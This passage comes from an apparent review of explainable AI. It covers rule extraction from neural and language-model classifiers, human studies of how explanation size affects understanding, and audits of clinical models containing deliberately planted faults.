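| Yeast | 10 | 445 | 66 | 7 | 37 | 9.4 | 0.913 |
| Contraceptive choice | 3 | 442 | 86 | 5 | 18 | 4.7 | 0.836 |

The number of classes explains little of the variation in rule counts. Waveform has three classes and needed the most rules, while page blocks has five and needed few. The mushroom rules do summarise the data, since each accounts for almost 150 records. On contraceptive choice, the plain tree used 86 rules, each with nearly eight conditions and describing about five women, which is close to listing the cases one by one. CORTEX reduced the 86 rules to 18, but these disagreed with the network on 16 percent of the same women.

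A rule set is not small if it needs another rule for every few cases, even if the total looks modest. There is also a limit on the total number of conditions, but only experiments with readers can show what it is. The CORTEX sets for mushrooms and credit have about 37 and 53 conditions, which someone could read in full. Those for yeast, waveform and abalone have 300 to 350, and the 77 rules for Cora have about 620. A reader can look up the rule for one case in sets this long but is unlikely to understand the set as a whole.

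Rule sets also differ in how many cases their broadest rules cover. On Cora, the ten broadest of the 77 rules cover 80 percent of the papers, so the roughly 80 conditions in those ten rules describe most of the network's behaviour. The ten broadest of LogicXGNN's 318 rules cover only 35 percent.

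## Rules for language-model classifiers

A formula such as "not feathers and milk" is readable because each symbol stands for a meaningful yes/no fact about an animal, and someone had recorded those facts before the search began. Text doesn't come with such entries. A language model receives a message as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into hundreds of unnamed numbers. Anyone who wants to explain a language-model classifier with a short formula therefore has to decide first what the formula's symbols will stand for.

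Rules can test which words a text contains, but most words appear in few messages, and their meaning depends on their neighbours. "Bad" counts against a film in "a bad film" and slightly in its favour in "not bad at all". In the experiments described below, a weighted score over 16 literal words matched a spam classifier on 92 percent of messages but a sentiment classifier on only 62 percent, 6 points above the majority baseline.

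In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead took their symbols from inside the network. For each class, they picked the neurons in one layer whose activity best separated that class from the others, and turned each neuron's activity into a yes/no condition such as "neuron 12 is above 0.4". They built rules from these conditions, then looked for words to link to the conditions. For example, if hiding "happy" in a text turned a condition off, they linked that condition to "happy".

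One test used a small language model that sorts tweets into four emotions. Rules built on the model's sixth layer had the same task accuracy as the model, about 80.6 percent, but the rules and the model could still disagree on up to 39 percent of inputs.

Geng and colleagues also report much shorter rules than earlier methods on tabular datasets, but they seem to have compared their own average rule length with the other methods' total lengths. For the MAGIC telescope dataset, they list ECLAIRE as having 392 rules and an "average clause length" of 1,513. Dividing 1,513 by 392 gives 3.9 conditions per rule, close to the 3.8 in the Bern2Edge comparison. The same correction gives CGXplain 1.6 conditions per rule, fewer than NeuroLogic's 3.6.

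### Reading words from hidden layers

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, start with symbols that already have names. They use the Jacobian lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

In each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a fixed table, U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next. States in earlier layers are in a different format, so applying U to them directly often gives nonsense. The lens first converts them with a matrix J:

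word scores = U · norm(J · h)

Here h is the hidden state and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. For each layer, J is the effect of a small change in h on the last layer's states at the same token and all later ones, averaged over many texts. The top-scoring words are the ones h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. It can only find concepts that correspond to a single token in the vocabulary, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of a model's layers.

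J-Miner builds a rule in five steps:

1. Run the classifier on each text and record the lens's top three words at every token, in each of the last ten of its 24 layers.
2. Make one yes/no variable for each word, which is on if the word turned up at any token in any of those layers. Discard words that name the task or its classes, such as "spam" or "toxic", and words that turned up in fewer than 3 percent of texts.
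3. Rank the variables by how well they separate the classifier's decisions.
4. Keep the top K.
5. Fit a rule over these K variables to the classifier's decisions.

The ranking scores each variable by the gap between how often it is on in each of the classifier's two predicted classes. If "cash" is on for 70 percent of the messages that the classifier labels spam and 10 percent of the others, the gap is 0.6. The rule "spam if 'cash' is on" then matches the classifier on 70 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second, an average of 80 percent. Gao and colleagues prove that the best rule using only a given variable averages ½ + gap/2, so the ranking puts the best single variables first. It ignores overlap between variables, but this reduces agreement only slightly for small rules. Rules using the two top-ranked variables matched the classifiers on 81.1 percent of new texts, compared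 with 82.1 percent for the best pair from an exhaustive search.

The rule takes one of two forms. The first is a Boolean formula with at most five literals, where "not worse" means only that the variable "worse" is off. The second is a weighted score,

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K,

where each c is 1 if its variable is on and 0 otherwise, and the rule gives the positive class when z is above zero. Either way, J-Miner needs the classifier's hidden states, so it can't explain a black box.

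### How often the rules match

Gao and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights, for each of nine tasks. Six tasks have two classes: spam in text messages, sentiment in tweets, formality, sentiment in film reviews (IMDB), toxic comments and sarcastic headlines. The other three are hate speech (HateXplain) and two sets of voice commands, one with three classes (SNIPS-3) and one with seven (SNIPS-7). They tested the rules on about 300 to 665 new texts per task. The table gives fidelity in percent.

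| Task | Majority baseline | 16 literal words | Boolean formula | Weighted score, 16 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment (tweets) | 56.2 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 52.2 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| HateXplain | 47.7 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
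| SNIPS-3 | 33.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| SNIPS-7 | 14.0 | 81.7 | 86.5 | 86.3 |

On the two-class tasks, the weighted scores averaged 88.8 percent and the Boolean formulas 86.0 percent. Five literals are almost as good as 16 weights on most of these tasks, though not on IMDB or sarcasm. For the last three tasks, the limit of five literals applies to each class, so a set of formulas for SNIPS-7 can have 35 literals. On HateXplain, the advantage over literal words is 2 points or less and, with 600 test texts, could easily be due to chance.

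A single variable gives an average of 76.7 percent on the two-class tasks, compared with 60.8 percent for a single literal word. Each additional variable then adds less: four variables give 85.0 percent, 16 give 88.8 and 64 give 91.3. Sarcasm still rises from 75.0 to 82.8 percent between 16 and 64 variables.

For three tasks, Gao and colleagues proved the minimum number of variables a weighted score needs to match the classifier on at least 90 percent of the texts used to build the rule. The minimum is one for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. Such proofs are rare in this field, but these cover only the texts used to build the rule. On new comments, the two-variable toxicity score matched the classifier 86 percent of the time.

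The literal-word rules are a weak baseline because 16 words can't cover the many ways of praising or criticising a film. A score over thousands of words would probably match the classifier much more closely. It would be too long to read, but it would show how much of the advantage over the literal-word rules comes from the hidden layers and how much from the 16-word limit.

Gao and colleagues found similar results on four of the tasks with larger versions of Qwen and small models from the Gemma, Llama and Phi families. Fidelity with 16 variables ranged from 77 to 95 percent and was always at least 11 percentage points higher than with literal words. Average fidelity fell slightly as the Qwen models got larger, from 89.9 percent at 0.8 billion weights to 87.7 percent at 4 billion.

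### What a variable called "worse" measures

For the test tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "bad", "worse" and "amazing" are all on, although only "bad" appears in the tweet. The lens detected "amazing" at the token "soooo". In the weighted score, "bad" and "worse" outweigh "amazing", so the rule labels the tweet negative, as the classifier does.

On average, a variable's own word appears in the text in only about 10 percent of the cases where the variable is on. When Gao and colleagues ignored those cases and refitted the scores, mean fidelity barely changed, at 88.6 percent. When they kept only those cases, it fell to 63.3 percent, lower than for the 16 literal words.

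Readers of the rule "negative if 'worse' is on" will misunderstand it unless they know what turns the variable on. When it is on, at least one hidden state somewhere in the text made the model more likely to produce "worse". The lens records up to 30 words per token, so a tweet of 20 tokens gives "worse" up to 600 chances to be recorded, and a long film review gives it thousands.

The fidelity scores are not evidence that the names are good. On four tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced the Jacobian lens with two other ways of reading the hidden states, keeping 16 variables each time.

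| Source of the variables | Mean fidelity | Names that are English words |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 89.9% | 63 of 64 |
| Table U applied directly | 90.8% | 24 of 64 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 91.7% | none, the variables have only numbers |

Applying U directly gave names such as "erci" and "pekt", along with tokens from Arabic and Chinese scripts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits hidden states into thousands of unnamed features, which someone must then name. The rules with unreadable symbols were as small as the others and matched the classifiers slightly more often.

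A feature's label can also fit some texts and fail on others. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this for sparse autoencoder features in the language model Gemma-3-27B. Another language model had labelled each feature from the texts that activate it most. Karne chose features whose labels describe a topic or meaning and which were active for both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. These features failed to activate on the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as on an English rewording.

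They also missed Serbian text in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin script. An auditor who relied on a label such as "violent content" would have no warning of this. Karne treats the fourfold figure as an upper limit, because the selection favoured features that work in English and Russian. J-Miner takes its names from the vocabulary rather than from example texts, but nobody has tested them in this way, and its nine tasks are all in English.

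### Evidence or verdict

The variables might also reflect a prediction that the classifier has already made. "Bad" is close to a synonym for "negative", and "hate" is a likely word for a model that has just classified a comment as toxic. J-Miner excludes the class names but keeps words like these. If the prediction turns "bad" on, a rule that predicts "negative" from "bad" explains very little.

To find when the classifier's answer becomes readable, Gao and colleagues used the lens to see which class each layer favoured at the final prompt, "Decision:", after which the classifier answers. In the tweet, film review and toxicity tasks, the class favoured at layer 14, the first layer that J-Miner reads, matched the final answer on only 55 to 60 percent of texts. Yet variables from layer 14 alone gave rules with 83 to 89 percent fidelity. On these tasks, the variables carry information before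 the answer appears at the final prompt.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the instructions come before the text and name both classes, so the model could form a judgement while it processes the text and pass it to the final prompt later. Leaving out the last token of the text lowered fidelity on toxicity from 90.5 to 85.5 percent, which would make sense if that token's state held a summary of the whole comment. On spam and formality, where the rules match the model best, the verdict was already readable at the final prompt by layer 10 for spam and layer 14 for formality, so the variables for those tasks may largely repeat it.

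A more direct test is to edit the text. Gao and colleagues took the variable that contributed most to the rule's score, deleted the words where the lens had found it, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. In one toxic comment, the lens had found "hate" at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13, so it no longer classified the comment as toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" instead did not change the classification.

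Most cases were less clear. Averaged over the six tasks, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction 61 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when the same number of random words was deleted. The rules therefore identify words that affect the classifier's score, but often mispredict the effect of removing those words. For film reviews, the prediction was right only 51 percent of the time. The test left out more than a third of the texts, for example because no variable was on or the deletion would have removed at least half the words.

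### The classifier or the task

A rule can agree with an accurate classifier just because the rule is also good at the task. To test whether it describes the classifier or only the task, one can check the texts that the classifier gets wrong, since a rule that describes only the task would not be expected to repeat those mistakes. The six two-class test sets contain 281 such texts.

| Rule | Mistakes reproduced, of 281 | Share |
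|---|---|---|
| 16 variables, weights fitted to the classifier | 186 | 66.2% |
| Same variables, weights fitted to the true labels | 179 | 63.7% |
| 16 literal words, weights fitted to the classifier | 143 | 50.9% |

With two classes, guessing would reproduce about half of the mistakes, so the literal-word rules appear to capture nothing specific to the classifier. The J-Miner rules do better, but they still miss a third of the mistakes, whereas they matched the classifier on about 90 percent of the texts it got right. Some of this difference is expected because classifiers tend to make mistakes on borderline texts, where their decisions are harder to imitate. Even so, the rules are less reliable on the classifier's mistakes, which matter most to an auditor looking for faults.

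Fitting the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's decisions, as in the second row of the table, made the rule reproduce only seven fewer of the classifier's mistakes. It lowered the rule's overall fidelity only from 88.8 to 88.7 percent. The weights therefore contain very little information specific to this classifier. They reflect associations that anyone who knows the task could have guessed, such as "bad" counting against a film and "cash" suggesting spam.

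The rule still reproduces more mistakes than guessing would because its variables come from the classifier's hidden states. If the classifier misreads an ironic tweet as praise, the variable "happy" may turn on, and even a rule with sensible weights will then repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues also used the classifier's decisions to choose the 16 variables, so the refitted rule still depends partly on those decisions.

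The classifier's distinctive behaviour therefore lies mostly in when each variable turns on, which the rule doesn't explain. A useful further test would take the variables from a different model trained on the same task. If the rule then reproduced as many of the first classifier's mistakes, those mistakes would come from texts that mislead any model. If it reproduced far fewer, the first classifier's hidden states would carry information specific to that classifier.

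### Running the rule without the classifier

A person can't apply a J-Miner rule to a message by hand, because reading the message doesn't show whether "worse" is on. Such values have to come from the classifier or from another network that predicts them.

Gao and colleagues trained such a network, with 33 million weights, to predict the 16 values from the text, while keeping the rule's weights fixed. The network is only about a twenty-fourth of the classifier's size, but an explanation that runs on its own still consists of 16 named variables and 33 million weights that nobody can read.

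The network predicted all 16 values correctly for only 18 percent of texts and made 3.7 errors per text on average. Yet the rule matched the classifier more often with the predicted values (91.1 percent of the time) than with the real ones (88.8 percent). When Gao and colleagues also trained the network to imitate the classifier's outputs, the average rose to 4.2 errors per text, but the rule matched the classifier 93.3 percent of the time.

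The errors helped because they mostly pushed the score towards the classifier's prediction. For the tweet about *Twilight*, the first version of the network turned "amazing" off and seven additional negative variables on, which moved the score from −2.3 to −8.8. The variables were conveying the classifier's prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, meaning that a named concept carries more information about the answer than the concept itself would provide.

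The clearest case is sarcasm, where the rule matched the classifier on 75.0 percent of headlines with the real values and on 89.3 percent with values from the network trained on verdicts. Yet this network predicted the values worse for sarcasm than for any other task. The second version is better on fidelity alone, but its list of active variables describes the classifier's hidden states less accurately.

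The rule isn't needed for this level of fidelity either. The same small network, trained to give the verdict directly without the variables or rule, matched the classifier 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent when it used them. The difference was not statistically significant on any task.

### Programs for attention heads

The Python programs that Hayes and colleagues obtained from a language model need only the text as input, so anyone can run them without the original model. But each one imitates an attention head, which is only a component of a model, so it predicts attention weights rather than a class. Its overlap score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of words, divided by the sum of the larger. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one word and 0.2 on another, and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67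 percent. The average of 69 percent for GPT-2 corresponds to putting roughly 18 percent of the attention on the wrong words. The paper's appendix gives a lower average, 61 percent, without explaining the difference.

In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing attention heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting the same heads did, at every level tested, which is evidence that the programs capture some of what the heads do. The question-answering results are less convincing. Hayes and colleagues could replace 30 to 40 percent of the heads without a significant loss, but deleting heads worked almost as well until about half were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Many of the well-matched heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, so a very short program can imitate them.

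## How size affects human understanding

The number of literals, nodes or rules measures interpretability only if people find shorter explanations easier to understand. That would mean people apply a shorter explanation faster and with fewer mistakes, and predict the classifier better after reading it. Researchers can test each of these claims by giving people explanations of different sizes and recording their times and answers. The pacX, mimic program and Synplicate studies didn't do this.

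### How often anyone checks

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large publication database and counted 128 (0.7 percent) that had tested an explanation with people. The true share is almost certainly higher, because they identified these tests by searching titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" but left out "user study", which is probably the most common one.

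Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to analyse 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and it found user studies in 11 percent of them. The model's answers matched a human reader's on 22 of 25 spot checks, but these covered 20 questions, so few if any concerned user studies. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers, which found that one in five evaluated with users. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97 percent of papers said that explanations serve users, though most included no user study.

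Some of the existing tests are weak. Suh and colleagues found 13 papers that didn't report how many people took part, and many that simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

### Alien recipes and alien medicines

The two studies that measured the effect of size in most detail are *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), by largely the same team. In both, the researchers wrote rule sets by hand to describe which foods an invented alien likes in different situations, or which drugs suit its symptoms. They chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge, and gave participants a dictionary of categories (bagels, for example, are grains).

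In the 2018 study, participants saw a situation, a rule set and a recommendation, and said whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The 2019 study added two tasks, in which participants worked out a recommendation themselves or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

The researchers varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of terms in each line's output from 2 to 5. They also introduced 1 to 5 new concepts, such as "windy", which one rule set defined as "coughing or checking the news". They either named each concept and reused the name or wrote out its conditions wherever they were needed. Finally, they varied how often the input conditions recurred. The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

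| Change to the rule set | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term per output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

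Every increase in size made people slower, which supports the claim about speed. The effects of new concepts and of naming them remain significant in all four columns after correction for the number of tests. The effect of lines does so in three, the exception being recipes in 2019. (The text of the 2019 paper says that lines mattered only for recipes, but its own table shows the reverse.)

Each line added about three times as much time in the 2018 study as in the 2019 study, although the materials were very similar. A line count can therefore suggest which of two rule sets is slower to use, but not how much slower.

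A rule set is often shorter when it names a concept once and reuses the name, but this made people 8 to 15 seconds slower. Both teams had expected it to make people faster. Readers may have been slower because they had to find two lines, one defining the concept and one using it.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. The 2019 paper found no significant effect from any change in size. The 2018 paper also reports little effect, but going from 2 lines to 10 seems, from its figures, to have lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points for recipes and 14 for medicines. Only the drop for medicines is significant after correction. These estimates treat the published weights as changes in the share of correct answers. The paper calls them logistic regression weights, but a logistic regression on about a thousand answers per experiment could not estimate them so precisely. In the medicine experiment,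 accuracy also rose by about 4 points with each new concept, perhaps because people read harder rules more carefully.

Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any extra difficulty would show up mainly in response times. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already apply a rule set. The 2018 analysis covers 452 of 600 recruits, and the 2019 analysis covers 367 of 900.

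Participants were less satisfied with longer rules. In the 2018 study, adding eight lines lowered the average satisfaction rating by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. In the 2019 study, it raised rated difficulty by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Lage and colleagues warn that participants may simply have preferred tasks they could finish quickly, because these paid more per hour.

The type of question often mattered more than the size of the rule set. In the 2019 experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a change would alter the answer than to give a recommendation, while eight more lines added only 8 or 9 seconds. People also made significantly more mistakes on the questions about changes.

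### Format and layout at a similar size

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of presenting a credit-scoring model. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred and were more accurate with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid. Other experiments have favoured trees or structured text, so it is still unclear which format is best.

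Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, kept the rules the same and changed only their layout. They recruited 338 people to answer questions about 18 rules with up to three conditions each. Some participants saw the rules as ordinary lines of text, and others saw them in a grid with one column per feature. To predict an outcome from the rules, people took about 40 seconds with the text and about 19 seconds less with the grid. Accuracy was close to 100 percent with both. By the 2018 estimates for alien rules, removing five or six lines would save about the same amount of time as switching to the grid did.

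*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) tested rules that people might use in practice, learned from data on credit-card customers. Seventy students in a machine-learning class took part, and 66 passed a screening question. Each student used one model from each of five methods to make predictions for two customers. Wang's own method, MARS, produced the smallest models, with 10 conditions on average, and these were the fastest to use. Students took more than twice as long with models from the two oldest methods, which averaged 23 and 35 conditions.

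Accuracy didn't follow size in the same way. Students made the most mistakes with an ordered list that averaged 15 conditions and did better with an unordered set that averaged 17. Wang suspects the "else if" structure caused the difficulty, since a reader has to check that no earlier rule applies. With about 132 answers per method, small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

The MARS count also understates size, because one condition can list several values. Wang's example is a rule for people who live in any of four states and are married or divorced. It has two conditions, but with one value per condition it would become eight rules with 16 conditions in total.

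### Predicting a neural network from a small tree

Whereas the alien studies had no classifier behind their rules, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested in *Rules or Weights?* whether people can use a surrogate to predict a real neural network. They trained small networks on six features from each of two public tables, one of wines and one of mushrooms. Some of their 340 participants saw a decision tree that imitated the network, some saw a weighted sum, and some saw both in alternation. The simpler trees had a depth of two and at most three tests, and the others had a depth of three and at most seven tests.

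The researchers chose cases so that the surrogate tree agreed with the network on 90 percent of them. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would therefore have scored 90 percent, and someone who guessed would have scored 50 percent.

| Explanation | Mushrooms, in view | Mushrooms, from memory | Wine, in view | Wine, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.7% | 63.9% | 74.8% | 63.9% |

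If people's mistakes in reading the tree are unrelated to the tree's errors, a reader who follows the tree correctly with probability a predicts the network's output with probability 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a). Based on their scores, people would then have followed the tree correctly about 86 percent of the time for mushrooms and 81 percent for wine when they could see it, but only 67 percent from memory.

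Depth had no significant effect, so this study doesn't support the idea that a smaller tree helps people predict the network. It isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because there were only about 28 people for each combination of table, explanation and complexity, and a comprehension test had excluded 300 others.

Neither format was better in every test. People who had learned the weighted sum for wine scored 72.3 percent from memory, well above those who had learned the tree. For mushrooms, people scored 65.6 percent with the weighted sum in view, 13 points lower than with the tree.

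Participants also had to change one feature so that the network would give the other answer. With the wine trees, they succeeded only 26.8 percent of the time. Even someone who read a tree correctly could fail, because its thresholds often don't match the points where the network's answer changes. The loan formula "income > 25 and debt < 50" has the same fault, which shortening it would not fix. Under the formula, applicant 7, with an income of 30 and a debt of 60, could get a loan by reducing the debt to 49. The network would still reject the application, because it in effect approves when income exceeds debt.

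### Differences that a literal count misses

Counts of literals usually treat "fins" and "not fins" as equally long. None of these experiments compared rules with and without negation, but one tested a related difficulty. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, showed 99 people examples of flowers, mushrooms and cacti with explanations, then asked them to classify new examples without explanations. Participants were right on 82 percent of the cases that belonged to the class and 70 percent of those that didn't. This suggests that people find it harder to use such rules to reject a case, but it doesn't show how much harder a "not" makes a formula to understand.

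The same experiment compared two ways of simplifying an explanation. One removed details that made no difference to the classification, and the other grouped values with the same effect, such as "water or mud". Grouping improved accuracy, and using both methods together made people faster. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy or speed, perhaps because only 15 people were in that group. Grouping may have helped by telling readers more. If an explanation says only that a flower needs water because it grows in water, readers have to guess whether a flower that grows in mud needs it too, so the longer wording is more useful here.

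Numbers are another difficulty. The alien rules contained none, so their results don't show how well people handle thresholds. In a preliminary study of 24 students by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, some participants recalled the wrong threshold or forgot which feature came next. Readers also have to convert rescaled thresholds, such as pacX's "age < 0.25", back into ordinary units. If ages in the table run from 17 to 90, this condition means "younger than about 35", but readers can't work that out from the formula alone because it doesn't include the age range. Printing the threshold in years would remove this problem without changing the number of literals.

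Familiar words can also distort a test. Yuan and colleagues began with rules about diabetes, but people in a pilot study answered from intuition and hardly looked at the rules. The researchers then invented a disease and replaced features such as age and body mass index with the names of minerals. A loan officer reading "debt < 50" might likewise answer from experience instead of from the formula. Unfamiliar symbols prevent such guessing, but readers have to look up or remember what each one means.

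### Following a rule and noticing its mistakes

An auditor needs to know how to calculate a model's answer and when to distrust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested both skills. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula, a weighted sum, while others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same predictions for the apartments in the test.

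People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, which supports the claim that a small explanation helps people predict a model. But they didn't follow the model more closely when doing so would have improved their own estimates. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't.

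The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out what was odd about these apartments, and the difference almost disappeared, so the problem was probably one of attention. A smaller formula may be less distracting, but people still can't tell that a model's output is wrong just by being able to calculate it.

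Explanations can also make people too trusting. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 survey, reports that rule-based explanations often made users rely more on a model's predictions, even wrong ones. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested explanations in a chess tutor and argue that most explanations raise satisfaction whether or not they are correct. Users' satisfaction with a short formula is therefore poor evidence that they understand the classifier.

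### From "fewer than eight literals" to "highly interpretable"

The pacX formulas averaged between 6.2 and 7.3 literals, and several results suggest that most people could read explanations of this length. Wang's students worked fastest with models of about 10 conditions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate with eight or fewer concepts per explanation and most often preferred fewer than 16.

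People may prefer shorter explanations. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) describes a test in which people compared two explanations of a meeting schedule. They favoured an explanation with two reasons over one with three, and the preference was stronger when the longer explanation had four.

These findings don't justify calling the pacX formulas highly interpretable. The formulas contain negations and rescaled thresholds, whose effects these experiments didn't measure. Even with small trees, people in the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues scored well below what they would have scored by reading the trees perfectly.

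The formulas' own errors are a larger obstacle. If the accuracy of 0.69 on Adult is fidelity to the network, a reader who applied the formula perfectly would still predict the network's output correctly only 69 percent of the time. A reader who misapplied it in 15 percent of cases, independently of its errors, would be right 0.85 × 0.69 + 0.15 × 0.31 = 63 percent of the time. Making the formula easier to read could therefore raise this second reader's accuracy by at most 6 points, while the formula's own errors leave even a perfect reader 31 points short of full accuracy.

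### Why researchers count anyway

Size is still a reasonable stand-in for ease of understanding while a search is running, because a solver may compare thousands of formulas in a few minutes and nobody could test each one on people. The count is also repeatable. In both alien studies, more lines meant longer response times. Lage and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine anyone finding a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five.

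A size count is most reliable for comparing explanations that share a format, vocabulary and layout. It is less reliable for comparing an ordered list with an unordered set, or rules about age in years with rules about rescaled age. The same limits apply to the explainability scores in Pareto searches.

Cost is a weaker reason not to test explanations on people once the search has finished and only a few formulas remain. Yuan and colleagues paid 338 participants $4 each for a session of about 25 minutes, a total of roughly $1,350 before platform fees. For a similar sum, the pacX study could have measured how often people given its formulas correctly predicted the network's answers on new inputs.

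## Whether explanations reveal planted faults

An auditor usually wants an explanation to find what is wrong with a classifier, so an explanation is useful for this purpose if it leads the auditor to a real fault. Researchers can measure this by building a fault into a model, giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know about the fault, and checking whether the auditor names it in the report. The decision tree in the pacX experiments also had a known answer, but it contained no fault.

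### How a faithful formula can miss a fault

Suppose a lender's network wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 applicants because they live in one postal district. Formula A omits the district and matches the network on everyone else, so its fidelity is 99 percent. Formula B has one more literal, "not in district 7", and matches the network on those 100 people, but a badly placed income threshold makes it disagree with the network on 300 others. Its fidelity is 97 percent. A Pareto search would discard B because A is shorter and more faithful, but the auditor would learn about the district only from B.

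Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, built networks with a fault of this kind. The networks classify radiotherapy requests as suitable for automated planning or needing a physicist, and a written protocol of four rules defines the right answers. One rule sends any request that names a missing body structure to a physicist. In three networks, the researchers planted an exception that sent most such requests to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

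On about 400,000 requests outside that window, the three networks each departed from the protocol only 354 to 473 times. The protocol's four rules therefore explain these networks with 99.9 percent fidelity, but omit the fault completely. Including the window would hardly change the figure, since only about 1 in 400 uniformly drawn requests falls in it and names a missing structure.

### Thirty-two stroke models

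Liu and Yang (2026) report the most detailed test on real data in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Their models use 25 facts recorded at enrolment to predict either whether a patient will die within six months or whether the patient will be dead or dependent at six months.

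For each of the two outcomes, they trained a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. They made three copies of each of these eight clean models and planted one fault in each copy, giving 24 faulty models.

The models output the log-odds of the bad outcome, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted risk p. In eight copies, Liu and Yang lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup, such as patients who had recently taken aspirin and had a visible infarct on their scan. This lowers a predicted risk of 50 percent to 27 percent. In another eight, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor. In the rest, they added a jump of 1.0, up or down, at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

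The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It audited each model three times and could only run code that sent inputs to the model and returned the log-odds. Log-odds are more informative than the predicted classes most explainers in this field work from. If the models had returned only "high risk" or "low risk", a shift of 1.0 would have been visible only in patients close to the cut-off.

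The prompt was to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. It named the three kinds of problem but didn't mention that anyone had planted one. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them. For a subgroup, the reported shift had to be at least half the true shift, and at least half of the patients who were in either the reported or the planted group had to be in both.

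### Three times as many terms

Astra's surrogates were sums of weighted features, terms that change slope at chosen thresholds, and products of two features. For comparison, an analyst fitted a 42-term surrogate with smooth curves for age, blood pressure and delay, plain weights for the other features, and two interactions. The table gives R² against the audited model's log-odds on later patients, which measures fidelity on a continuous scale. The last column gives the average gap in log-odds between Astra's surrogate and the model.

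| Audited model | R², Astra | R², analyst | Average gap, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 |
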